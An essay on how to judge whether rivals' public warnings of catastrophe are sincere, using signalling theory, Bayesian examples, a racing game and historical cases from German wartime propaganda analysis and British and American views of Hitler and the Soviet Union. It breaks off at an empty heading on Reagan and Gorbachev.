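# Sincere Belief and Strategic Signalling in Rivals' Warnings of Catastrophe

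## How a public warning can be tested for sincerity

Rival governments and companies sometimes warn the public of a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, a ruined climate or an AI system that people can no longer control. A warning is sincere if the speaker privately believes the danger is about as likely and as grave as they publicly claim. Many speakers also stand to gain from alarm, which can turn a rival's voters against a weapon, bring in money, slow a competitor or make a threat look serious. Economists and political scientists have theories about what listeners can learn from a speaker who has reasons to mislead them, and historians can sometimes compare public statements with private papers once the archives open.

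When Ronald Reagan met Arthur Hartman, his ambassador in Moscow, on 28 March 1984, he carried an index card asking whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or whether "all the huffing and puffing" was "just part of their propaganda". Those leaders had spent the previous year speaking of a growing danger of nuclear war. Jones (2013) published the card in *The 1983 War Scare*, a collection of declassified papers for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Jones read the papers as showing that the answer was "both", though he found no record of Hartman's reply.

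"Both" is a possible answer because Reagan's sentence combines the question of whether the speaker believes the warning with the question of whether the speaker would give it if it brought no advantage. When a government says a rival's new missiles make nuclear war likely, its leaders may believe this and be willing to say so even if it did them no good. They may believe it but speak up only because the warning could turn foreign voters against the missiles. They may think the danger is small and give the warning anyway, for the same reason. The oddest combination, which bureaucracies do produce, is leaders who disbelieve the warning and repeat it with nothing to gain, out of habit or because it is the official doctrine.

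Strategic signalling means saying or doing something because of its effect on an audience, whether or not the speaker believes it. A critic who shows that a speaker profits from a warning has therefore not shown whether the speaker believes it. People easily forget this, because finding a motive feels like catching the speaker in a lie.

Judging sincerity is complicated in almost every real case because belief has degrees and a government or company has many members. A leader who privately puts the chance of war at 5 per cent but talks as if it were 50 is exaggerating a real belief rather than inventing one. Some Soviet leaders in 1983 may have been frightened while others were pretending, in which case the question "did Moscow believe it?" has no single answer.

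### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or abandon without penalty. A foreign minister who tells an interviewer that war is close is engaging in cheap talk if the minister could say the opposite next week without penalty. Such a warning is hard to judge because frightened and unfrightened ministers may both find the interview useful. In a pooling equilibrium, as *Signaling Games* (2007) describes it, every type of sender sends the same signal, while in a separating equilibrium different types send different ones. A speech that both types of minister would give provides little evidence of whether the speaker is frightened.

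Cheap talk can still convey limited information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who knows something the listener does not, and a listener whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to warnings. In it, the true danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants a response that matches the danger exactly, the speaker wants one 0.1 higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of the miss. The public cannot rely on precise reports, because it knows the speaker would always exaggerate a little. The most informative reports it can rely on use only two words, "low" for dangers under 0.3 and "high" for everything above. The public responds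 to "low" at 0.15 and to "high" at 0.65, the middle of each interval. The boundary is 0.3 because a speaker who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. "High" therefore covers everything from a moderate danger to the worst possible one. If the speaker wants a response 0.25 or more above what the facts warrant, the public can learn nothing from the speaker's reports.

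How much such talk can reveal depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. In a contest where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, it reveals nothing. Many scholars of international relations concluded from this that diplomatic words between adversaries hardly matter. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, rejected the general form of that conclusion, arguing that economists are wrong to assume, as they sometimes do, either that talk is never credible or that it leads to efficient outcomes.

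Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, made the corresponding case for diplomacy. His simplest illustration is a job applicant who claims long flying experience that nobody can check. If the employer is hiring a pilot and a steward, and the pilot's job pays more, the employer can put some trust in the claim, because an applicant who lies ends up at the controls of an aircraft. The employer's reaction to the claim deters the lie, even though making the claim carries no penalty in itself.

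Trager's historical case is from the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Otto von Bismarck's government replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would run against German interests. The exchange was private, so German voters could not punish Bismarck for backing down later, and Germany moved no troops. Under the usual theories, the Russians should have ignored the reply. Instead, they expected Germany to support Austria from then on, and a Russian diplomat wrote that his government gave up the idea of war for this reason. Trager argues that a threat is dangerous to the state that makes it, because a rival that believes it may look for new allies, arm, or strike first. A state that cares little about the issue will not take that risk, so making the threat is evidence that the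 state cares.

The reasoning carries over from threats to warnings if one asks what would happen to the speaker should everyone believe the warning. A company that calls its own product dangerous may bring in the regulators and lose customers, so an insincere company has some reason to keep quiet. A company that calls a rival's product dangerous has no such reason, and its words deserve correspondingly less weight. (The first case is less clean than it looks. If investors hear "dangerous" as "powerful", the warning doubles as an advertisement.)

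A second result of Trager's model is that a highly resolved state may say nothing if it expects a threat would only make the other side prepare for war. It does better to imitate an unresolved state and catch the opponent unprepared. Silence is therefore poor evidence that a government is not alarmed.

### Costs that an insincere speaker would not pay

A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere speaker would lose too much by imitating. The economist Michael Spence gave the idea its classic form in a 1973 model of the job market. An employer cannot see ability but can see a degree. If able people find degrees easier to get, the employer can use degrees to identify them, even when the course taught nothing useful. The signal must be worth sending for only one kind of sender, so a heavy burden alone is not enough.

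Political scientists took up the idea mainly to study resolve, meaning willingness to bear costs and run risks rather than give way. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show resolve, which he called tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms.

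- Tying hands: the sender pays later, and only on backing down. A president promises on television to defend an ally and will look weak or dishonest at home if the promise fails.
- Sinking costs: the sender pays now, whatever happens next. A government mobilises troops and cannot get the money back.
- Instalment costs: the sender pays later, whatever happens next. A state with a nuclear base abroad has to guard and staff it year after year.
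- Reducible costs: the sender pays now but can offset part of the payment by carrying out the threat. A government builds bomb shelters, which lower the cost of a war if one comes.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has looked for counterparts in AI. Its examples are public commitments to test models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips (instalments), and spending on models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs). However, a public commitment ties a company's hands only if somebody will notice a breach and penalise the company for it. Otherwise the company can abandon the commitment without penalty, and the commitment is cheap talk even if it is made formally.

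Most real acts combine these mechanisms. Quek's best example is the Cuban missile crisis. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, he told Americans to expect months of sacrifice, which committed him to instalment costs. He also said that the families of personnel at the American base at Guantanamo had left that day. Moving them was a reducible cost, because their absence would make fighting less painful. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. That report was among the items that reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement.

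There are at least two reasons not to rely too heavily on this theory when judging a warning. The first is that the same act may reflect either resolve or fear. Quek quotes General Carl Spaatz, a former chief of staff of the US Air Force, who thought that Soviet shelter-building could be among the best indicators of Soviet intentions. But a government would want shelters whether it planned to attack or expected to be attacked. The expense of building them rules out indifference, but an observer still can't tell whether the government is aggressive or afraid.

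The second reason is that sincere actors often avoid binding themselves. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on Cold War commitments, argues that states do not tie their hands, because a state that did so might end up in the wrong war. He contrasts this view with the tradition of the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained alliances, small garrisons abroad and deliberate brinkmanship as ways to remove a government's freedom to back out. Quek cites a study of a dozen great-power crises that found little evidence that leaders' fear of their own publics played a crucial role. If Reiter is even partly right, an observer should not expect many sincere speakers to bind themselves, and the absence of a binding commitment is only weak evidence of insincerity.

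### Evidence the speaker did not choose to give

The hospital order of 1962, which nobody announced to Moscow, is another kind of evidence. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished between signals, which a sender issues to create an impression and can issue falsely, and indices, which observers trust because they think the speaker cannot easily manipulate them. For example, a minister who gives a speech about an imminent attack is sending a signal, but if they also move their children out of the capital when they think nobody is watching, that decision is an index.

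Whether something counts as an index depends on what observers think. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), gives the example of social unrest in an adversary state. An official who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat unrest as an index of aggressive plans, and one that is hard to fake. A colleague who reads the same reports but doesn't hold that theory will see no connection. An index can also become unreliable once the adversary learns that it is being watched. For example, a government that learns foreign analysts are counting lit windows at its defence ministry can leave the lights on to mislead them.

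### How far one piece of evidence should move an observer

Bayes's rule expresses these differences as likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the speaker is sincere, divided by its probability if the speaker is not. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in any real case.

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.30 that a government's warnings are sincere. Its leader then gives a grave speech. A sincere leader would give such a speech with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.8, since the speech is useful either way. The observer's new probability is

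0.30 × 0.9 / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83, or about 0.33.

Next the government does something expensive, which a sincere government would do with probability 0.4 and an insincere one with probability 0.05. Starting from 0.325 (the unrounded figure is close to this), the observer gets

0.325 × 0.4 / (0.325 × 0.4 + 0.675 × 0.05), or about 0.79.

The likelihood ratio was 1.125 for the speech and 8 for the costly act. Because most sincere governments in this example would not perform the act, its absence lowers the probability of sincerity only from 0.33 to about 0.23, while its presence raises it to 0.79. This illustrates Reiter's point that a costly act can be much stronger evidence for a speaker's sincerity than its absence is against it.

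An observer who hears ten such speeches and multiplies by the ratio ten times would climb from 0.30 to 0.58, but this would be a mistake if all ten come from one decision to run a campaign, because the nine after the first add almost nothing. The 0.05 probability that an insincere government would do the expensive thing is also a judgement, and the result depends mostly on it. If another observer puts that probability at 0.3, perhaps because the act would please the arms industry, the same act takes that observer only to 0.39. Somebody who began with a 0.05 probability that the warning was sincere, instead of 0.30, ends at about 0.32 after both pieces of evidence and still thinks it probably insincere. People can therefore disagree a great deal about a speaker's sincerity without any of them reasoning badly, though real leaders and analysts may not revise their beliefs in this way.

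### Why racing does not refute fear

Perhaps the most common argument against a speaker's sincerity is that a speaker who believed the warning would stop doing the dangerous thing. For example, a government may warn of nuclear war while building missiles, or a company may warn of uncontrollable AI while training a larger model. A two-player game shows that this argument is partly right and partly wrong.

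Each player either holds back or races. Leaving disaster aside, each gets 10 if both hold back and 5 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 13 and the other gets 2. Disaster has probability 0 if both hold back, 0.10 if one races and 0.15 if both do. Disaster reduces each player's payoff by D, which depends on the player's beliefs. A player who thinks the danger is imaginary has D = 0, and a more frightened player has a larger D. The expected payoffs to one player are as follows.

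| D | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival holds back: race | Rival races: hold back | Rival races: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 9 | −2 | −1 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | −6 | −7 |

At D = 0 and D = 20, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though a player at D = 20 expects a 10 to 15 per cent chance of a loss twice as large as everything mutual restraint would bring them. At D = 40 the better choice depends on the rival. If the rival has stopped, the player stops too, because 10 beats 9. If the rival is racing, the player still races, because −1 beats −2. Someone who watches two players race therefore cannot tell whether their values of D are 0, 20 or 40, and so cannot tell whether they fear a catastrophe or dismiss the danger.

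In this game, a player with D above 60 holds back even against a racing rival, so racing is evidence against fear that great, and the popular argument is sound to that extent. But the threshold depends on how much risk the player's own racing adds, here 0.05. If a player thinks the rival will cause most of the danger anyway, and that joining in adds only 0.01, the threshold rises from 60 to 300. A player who thinks their own participation makes disaster less likely, because they would be the more careful of the two, will race at any value of D. That belief may be sincere or an excuse, so an observer has to judge it before judging the conduct.

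Public calls for both sides to stop are also weak evidence of sincerity. Mutual restraint yields 10 at every value of D, while mutual racing yields 5, 2, −1 or −7, depending on D. Every type of player therefore prefers a joint halt to a race, including the one who thinks the danger is imaginary. That player has a further reason to call for a halt, because if the rival stops, they can race alone and get 13. Signing a treaty that would truly bind both sides is weak evidence too, since every type prefers the joint halt it would secure.

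Strongly fearful players differ from the others in what they do once the rival has verifiably stopped and they remain free to go on. The players at D = 0 and D = 20 then race, and the player at D = 40 does not. The stop must be verifiable because, at D = 40, holding back is the better choice only if the player puts the probability that the rival has stopped above one half. A frightened player who cannot check will keep racing for lack of information, and an observer who blames this on insincerity is mistaken.

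Even this test is imperfect. The game is played once, but real rivals meet repeatedly, so an unafraid player might hold back for a while to avoid provoking the other into starting again. A larger problem is that an observer may have to wait a very long time for a rival to stop in a way that anyone can verify, and must rely on less direct evidence until then.

### The tests

The cases draw on seven kinds of evidence, and few of them offer all seven.

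- Private records, meaning letters, minutes, intercepts or testimony that their makers did not intend for the public. If leaders tell each other what they tell the crowd, that is strong evidence of belief. It is not conclusive, since an official who writes a minute is also writing for superiors, rivals in the next department and sometimes for posterity.
- Costs borne. The relevant figure is the net one. A company that gives up a contract because of its warnings has paid something, but the warnings may have brought in other customers.
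- Actions that the belief implies. A government that expects a nuclear attack has reason to disperse its bombers, watch for signs of the attack and see to its hospitals. If it does these things quietly, so much the better as evidence, because a performance needs an audience.
- Different messages to different audiences. A speaker who is alarmed in front of voters and relaxed in front of investors or foreign envoys has some explaining to do.
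- Insiders' testimony, from defectors, retired officials or departing employees. They know things that outsiders cannot, and they also have grudges, loyalties and the benefit of hindsight.
- Independent checks of the danger, by people who do not answer to the speaker. These bear on sincerity only indirectly. If the speaker's own experts had reported that the danger was negligible, belief becomes harder to credit; if most outside experts were worried as well, it becomes easier.
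- Later archives. These can settle questions that were hopeless at the time, but states open them selectively and sometimes close them again. Jones had to rely heavily on American documents for the Soviet side of 1983, in part because Russian archives had withdrawn material that scholars could once see.

A conversation on 28 March 1984, the day of Reagan's question, illustrates the test of different audiences. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* describes a lunch that day between Hartman and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Hartman complained that Dobrynin spoke of wanting to move ahead while people in Moscow were telling everyone that there was no hope in dealing with the administration. This looked like duplicity, but Dobrynin replied that the gloomy message had not come from officials, "only Arbatov", a Soviet expert on America who, he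 said, had non-governmental duties. The reply may have been evasive, but if it was true, the contradiction was between two men and did not show whether either of them meant what he said. An observer therefore has to establish who was speaking, and for whom, before treating a difference between messages as evidence.

All seven tests apply equally to people who deny a danger. A company that calls the risks of its product imaginary is also speaking to an audience, and could lose sales if that audience disbelieves it. Its private records, its spending and the testimony of its former staff are evidence of whether it is sincere. If it would issue the same denial whether it was confident or worried, the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the speech in the example.

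None of this establishes whether the danger is real. A sincere belief may be false. The player at D = 40 acts on a guess about probabilities, and if the true probability of disaster was zero, that player held back for nothing but was still telling the truth about their fear. A speaker who made up a danger for advantage was also still lying, even if the danger later came to pass.

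## German wartime broadcasts: inferences checked against captured records

Researchers can test a judgement of sincerity against archives only if somebody wrote the judgement down before the archives opened. During the Second World War, analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) studied German radio and press and recorded many inferences about what the leaders in Berlin believed and planned. Alexander George, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, compared some of these inferences with captured German documents in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956) and extended the comparison in his book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959).

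The FCC inherited the work from a small listening centre that opened at Princeton University in 1939. According to *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a history of American propaganda analysis, the centre aimed to understand the psychology behind Nazi broadcasts and possibly predict Axis moves. This was a new use for the study of texts. *An Examination of Content Analysis* (Krippendorff, 1967) recounts that researchers before the war had mostly described what newspapers and speakers said, or exposed their tricks. Wartime analysts already knew that Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, was a propagandist, and they needed to infer what thinking in his government had led him to broadcast a particular message in a given week.

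### From a change in wording to a policy

George assumed that propaganda is "inescapably related to real policies". A propagandist can lie about particular facts, but propaganda that ignored what the government was about to do would soon stop serving its purpose.

Analysts first hoped to use a direct method, inferring a coming action from a kind of propaganda that regularly preceded it. Some evidence supported this hope. Hans Fritzsche, a leading German propagandist, described to the Nuremberg tribunal how propaganda had prepared the way for several Nazi aggressions. Krippendorff also cites a study by Jacob that found a correlation between references to atrocities in German domestic propaganda and intended aggression.

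A government's reasons for preparing the public vary with the action it plans, as George's examples illustrate. A declaration of war, or the arrest of the regime's own leaders for treason, will shock people at home, so the government has reason to prepare them. A victory or a larger food ration is welcome even as a surprise. Leaders who half expect an offensive to fail may prefer not to mention it beforehand. The same silence could therefore precede good news, a doubtful attack or nothing at all.

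The FCC's analysts came to rely on what George called the indirect method, in which they worked backwards from a broadcast through the reasoning of the people who ordered it. An invented example shows the steps.

1. The analyst notices a change. German home radio has been promising the capture of a city within weeks, and the promise disappears.
2. The analyst looks for the propaganda aim. Dropping the promise would lower listeners' hopes.
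3. The analyst asks what expectation would make that aim sensible. Lowering hopes makes sense if the leaders now doubt that the city will fall soon.
4. The analyst infers the policy. Leaders with such doubts may be settling in for a siege or sending the troops elsewhere.

Each step of the inference has competing explanations. For example, the leaders may still expect the city to fall and want the news to come as a surprise. George borrowed the phrase "logic of the situation" from the philosopher Karl Popper and compared the procedure to a thought experiment in which the analyst changes one condition and asks what else would change. Here, the analyst would ask whether leaders planning a surprise would also have told listeners to expect a hard winter.

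A chain of inferences becomes less certain as it gets longer. If an analyst is 90 per cent sure of each of the three inferences, and the conclusion about policy depends on all of them, the analyst should be only about 73 per cent sure of that conclusion. If the analyst is 70 per cent sure of each, the figure falls to 34 per cent. This gives some support to the view of a CIA office that, Terrazas reports, later wanted propaganda analysts to confine themselves to the nature and direction of the propaganda and called any further conclusion "dangerous".

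Another wartime group, at the Library of Congress, followed the political scientist Harold Lasswell in counting words and symbols. Counts are easy for a second analyst to repeat, unlike the FCC's reasoning, but they do not show the speaker's purpose. References to revenge may rise because a new weapon is nearly ready, or because bombing has damaged morale and the public needs hope.

One of George's checks shows how counting references could mislead an analyst. In 1943 the question arose whether Germany would execute captured Allied airmen, as Japan had done. Goebbels wrote in his diary on 10 May that Hitler had no such intention. The German press could mention the strong language of the Japanese and Italians, but Goebbels had to keep it from suggesting that Germans should do the same. An analyst who only counted angry references to airmen could have predicted executions. The better clue was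 the absence of any suggestion in the press that Germany would follow Japan's example.

### A real weapon or a bluff

The promises of retaliation for Allied air raids raised the question of sincerity most directly. Time's *The Enemy* reported that Goebbels threatened a "terrible reply from Germany" and claimed that fear of it hung over the British "like a nightmare". Time's *One Fell Stroke* quoted a Berlin radio broadcast that promised to end the bombing with "one fell, drastic stroke". The broadcast committed Germany to very little, however, because it said the retaliation would find expression "spiritually as well as politically".

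The obvious alternative explanation was that no weapon existed. A government without one still had good reasons to frighten the British and console the Germans, and two London papers, the *Daily Herald* and the *Sunday Express*, dismissed the threat as pure propaganda. The British Air Ministry judged that the Germans were building launching sites for a new type of weapon in northern France. But the missiles took so long to arrive that some senior officers, according to General Walter Bedell Smith, suspected the sites were a gigantic hoax to draw bombers away from better targets. A launching site is a good index in Jervis's sense only as long as observers think nobody would build a fake one.

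British propaganda analysts, who worked on the problem alongside the Americans, gave most weight to what Goebbels told the German public. The CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of the book kept in the agency's files, calls their analysis brilliant. They assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German public about a new weapon, and concluded that Germany really did have one of some sort. They also reasoned that Goebbels would be careful not to promise retaliation too long before he could deliver it, and estimated that he would allow himself at most about three months. On that assumption, a promise made on 1 October (an invented date) would mean that German leaders expected to attack by about 1 January.

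Goebbels was committing himself to act, since he would lose the trust of his own public if nothing happened. A threat aimed only at British listeners carried much less of this risk.

This inference is weak because it assumes that Goebbels cared enough about later disappointment to avoid bluffing. A regime whose cities are burning may accept disappointment next spring in exchange for better morale this winter. Suppose, with invented figures, that he would make such a promise with probability 0.6 if the weapon was nearly ready and 0.2 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an observer who initially gave the weapon a 0.30 probability of being real would raise that to about 0.56. If desperation made him promise the weapon with probability 0.5 even when it was not nearly ready, the observer's estimate would rise only to about 0.34.

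The British government also had evidence from other sources. Time's *New Frightfulness* mentioned reports from informants who were not German, and German History in Documents and Images, a collection of translated sources, includes a British scientific intelligence report on the German rocket projects. The case therefore does not show that broadcasts alone would have been enough to tell a real weapon from a bluff.

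The weapon was real, and the first V-1s, small pilotless aircraft loaded with explosive, fell on London about a week after the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944. George also found what he called partial verification of the British analysis in Goebbels's diary for 10 September 1943. Hitler had told Goebbels that air raids on the research station at Peenemünde and on the launching sites had set preparations back by four to eight weeks. The entry shows that Goebbels had been told of a real weapon with a timetable, but not whether Hitler believed his own estimate. The attack came nine months later, so the estimate was much too hopeful. Analysts who date an attack from leaders' promises are relying on the leaders' expectations, which can be sincere but wrong.

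Goebbels had therefore told the truth about the weapon's existence. The claim about its power is more doubtful, since Berlin radio had promised a blow strong enough to influence the development of the war. Goebbels was still optimistic in *The Question of Revenge* (1944), his first article on the V-1 after it entered use. But the German Propaganda Archive at Calvin University, which published the translation, notes that he had realised Germans could come to expect too much of it. The threat was probably exaggerated, but based on a real belief.

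### Which inferences George could score

In each of his book's 20 case studies, George reconstructed how the analysts had reasoned, then compared their conclusions with German documents and the accounts of German officials. He could score an inference as right or wrong only where this material settled the point. According to Terrazas, the successes far outweighed the failures among the inferences he could score. The CIA review reports that George himself concluded, more cautiously, that propaganda analysis could be an objective diagnostic tool for certain kinds of inference and that its techniques could be improved.

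In his strongest checks, George compared an inference with a competing estimate from the same time. In late May 1943, Bedell Smith returned from conferences in Washington with an estimate that Germany would soon attack in Russia on a "monstrous" scale. George used captured papers to test the analysts' opposite inference, that no offensive like those of the previous two summers was coming. In an order of 13 March, Hitler had spoken only of taking the initiative in certain sectors, and on 7 May Goebbels wrote of a limited offensive towards Kursk, which Hitler launched on 5 July. George counted Kursk as limited, but it grew into one of the largest battles of the war, and a stricter scorer might have given the analysts only partial credit.

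The failures had more than one cause. The FCC's analysts did less well on the V-1 than the British. They also missed the signs in German propaganda before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, because nobody had briefed them to look for German concern about that region. They kept looking for German views about a landing across the Channel or in northern Europe. Better logic would not have helped here, because the analysts were asking the wrong question.

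A more basic limit was that a government planning a surprise may skip the usual propaganda preparation, leaving analysts nothing to find. George answered that learning the aims of a major action after it has begun often helps policymakers more than having predicted it. This is a fair defence of the analysts' usefulness, but in making it he conceded that they could not reliably give early warning.

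The scorable inferences were probably not a fair sample. George chose the cases in his article because historical material allowed some verification. According to the abstract of *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, he set out to codify the methods "which had been successfully applied". This is a sensible way to write a manual, but it reveals little about how often the same methods produced wrong inferences.

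Suppose analysts make 100 inferences, and the archives settle only 40 of them. If 30 of those 40 prove right, the score is 75 per cent. But if only half of the other 60 were right, the true figure is 60 per cent. The score could also be too low, because an inference has to be fairly specific before anyone can score it, and specific claims are easier to get wrong.

The captured records neither confirmed nor refuted some inferences. German broadcasts to Brazil changed in tone in 1942, and that May Hitler authorised a strong submarine attack in Brazilian waters, which sank five ships on 15 August. George thought the change of tone might have been part of the plan but found no document connecting the two. The checks on the V-1, the airmen and Kursk are also not fully independent, since all three draw on Goebbels's diary. George matched the inferences to the records himself, knowing how the war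 had turned out, which makes it easier to read a vague wartime sentence as correct.

### Where else the method could work

Nazi Germany was close to an ideal subject for this technique. Goebbels directed its propaganda centrally, so a change in wording probably reflected a decision near the top. Terrazas reports that a senior CIA official who wanted to extend the technique in 1949 thought it worked best on states with tightly controlled communications. Where ministries criticise each other through the press, or a company's executives speak freely in public, a new phrase may reflect only one person's opinion.

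German radio also produced enough material every day for analysts to learn what was normal, which made changes easier to recognise. During the Korean War, by contrast, US Army analysts tried to chart the themes of enemy leaflets but gave up, partly because the leaflets reached them too irregularly.

The method had at least one notable success outside Germany. On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops entered North Korea, American monitors inferred from an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that the force numbered at least 100,000, while other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". Terrazas considers the monitors' estimate fairly accurate. He also reports CIA claims that the method would have predicted Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc and possibly the Berlin blockade, but the agency made these claims after the events, so they deserve much less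 weight.

An opponent who knows about the method could try to exploit it. The American monitoring service openly analysed propaganda, so Goebbels could in principle have planted clues for it. But he would have had to mislead his own listeners to plant them in home broadcasts, which gave the British analysts some reason to trust promises made to Germans.

The last condition was Germany's defeat, after which American authorities salvaged close to 6,800 manuscript pages in Berlin in 1945. Doob's *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda* used these pages to reconstruct the minister's working rules. George could start checking wartime inferences within a few years of when analysts made them. Most governments keep their files closed for decades, so an analyst who studies such a government may never find out which assumptions were wrong. Policymakers have the same difficulty while events are unfolding.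 George noted that the wartime inferences were hard to validate at the time, and policymakers who asked for the evidence behind them often found it thin.

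## Which evidence leaders and intelligence agencies believed: Germany in the 1930s and the Soviet Union

George asked whether wartime analysts had been right about Germany. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist then at Princeton, asked what evidence governments relied on when they judged an adversary, rightly or wrongly. She studied British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, and views of the Soviet Union in the Carter administration from 1977 to 1980 and the second Reagan administration from 1985 to 1988. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and on interviews with former officials.

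The observers in these cases were trying to work out whether an adversary was expansionist, opportunistic (ready to take easy gains) or content with things as they were. This question is broader than whether a single warning was sincere, but it posed the same problem, because observers had to infer what a rival's leaders privately wanted from what those leaders said and did.

### The rival explanations

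Yarhi-Milo tested two explanations from existing theory. According to the capabilities thesis, observers infer intentions from the growth or decline of the adversary's armed forces. According to the behaviour thesis, they infer them from other costly acts, such as leaving an international institution, invading a weaker country or signing an arms control treaty. A related idea, which involves military doctrine, is that observers consider whether an adversary's forces look designed for attack or defence. She left that idea to her book *Knowing Thy Adversary*, noting that such indicators had little effect on leaders in these periods.

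Her own explanation, the selective attention thesis, is that the choice of evidence depends on who is observing. Political leaders notice what fits their expectations and their theories about the adversary. They also give extra weight to vivid information, especially their impressions of people they have met. Intelligence agencies rely on what they have learned to measure, which is mostly weapons and troops.

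She checked whether views of the adversary changed when the relevant evidence did, in the direction each explanation predicted, and whether leaders or agencies cited that evidence as their reason. For example, observers who judge by capabilities should change their minds about an adversary when an arms control treaty actually reduces its forces, while observers who judge by costly behaviour should do so when the adversary signs the treaty.

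She studied the American agencies through National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence community's most authoritative judgements, and analysed only the parts about intentions. For Britain she relied mainly on reports by the Chiefs of Staff, which combined the intelligence of the three armed services.

### Britain and Hitler's word

Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, took German public statements seriously. In April 1934 he urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves", because he thought German officials were giving more specific warnings than Britain had received before 1914. By mid-1934 he had concluded, partly from Hitler's writings and German broadcasts, that Hitler was determined to overturn the existing order in Eastern Europe soon.

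Neville Chamberlain, prime minister by the crises of 1938, gave more weight to what Hitler told him in private. They met that September over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that, despite the ruthlessness he thought he saw in Hitler's face, this was a man "who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. Some ministers thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence. Much of what Vansittart and Chamberlain relied on was cheap talk, which both men should have discounted under a strict reading of costly-signal theory.

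Chamberlain also saw costly acts, but he still thought Hitler's aims were limited after German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. He changed his view only in March 1939, when Hitler occupied most of what remained of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain then wrote that it was impossible to deal with Hitler after he had thrown his assurances to the wind.

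Yarhi-Milo attributes part of this change to the personal humiliation. That is plausible, but the occupation would have been strong evidence even for somebody who had never met Hitler. It directly contradicted what Chamberlain had told colleagues a year earlier, that seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia could not be Hitler's policy because he wanted to bring only Germans into the Reich.

The Chiefs of Staff reasoned from German rearmament. They thought Germany would not risk a war until it was ready for one, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, when he expected the German army to reach its peak. He was right about the date, but he too reasoned from military readiness, so the same method could produce different answers. The British evidence is also weaker on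 this point than the American. Political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job, and the Chiefs of Staff may have concentrated on military strength for that reason alone.

### Carter and Afghanistan

In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met in Vienna and signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration.

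Carter's advisers had disagreed about Soviet intentions for almost two years. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had taken office with the most negative view of Moscow. In February 1978 he gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention Soviet military strength. Brzezinski saw Soviet and Cuban support for Ethiopia in its war with Somalia as part of a larger plan, while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw attempts to exploit "targets of opportunity". Carter became more distrustful but still regarded the Soviet actions as opportunistic.

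In January 1980 Carter said the invasion of Afghanistan had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his time in office. Vance called the same expensive invasion an aberration and thought its main motive was defensive.

Yarhi-Milo argues that the meeting in Vienna helps to explain Carter's reaction to the invasion of Afghanistan. Carter had told Congress that he and Brezhnev had come to understand each other better "as leaders and as men". Brezhnev then justified the invasion by claiming that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter took as an insult to his intelligence. But Carter also gave a reason unrelated to Vienna, that the Soviet Union had sent a large army of its own into a previously nonaligned country. It is impossible to tell from the documents how much he would have changed his view for that reason alone.

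The intelligence agencies also disagreed among themselves, but they argued about different evidence. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau considered the Soviets opportunistic, while the military agencies considered them expansionist. All of them reasoned mainly from Soviet strength, and those that thought the Soviet Union was more confident in its power expected more aggression. In a 1978 estimate, the agencies expected assertive Soviet behaviour to continue as long as Moscow saw Western strength declining and its own increasing. Yarhi-Milo points out that this reasoning was partly circular, because the agencies used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then used those estimates to infer intentions.

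### Reagan and Gorbachev

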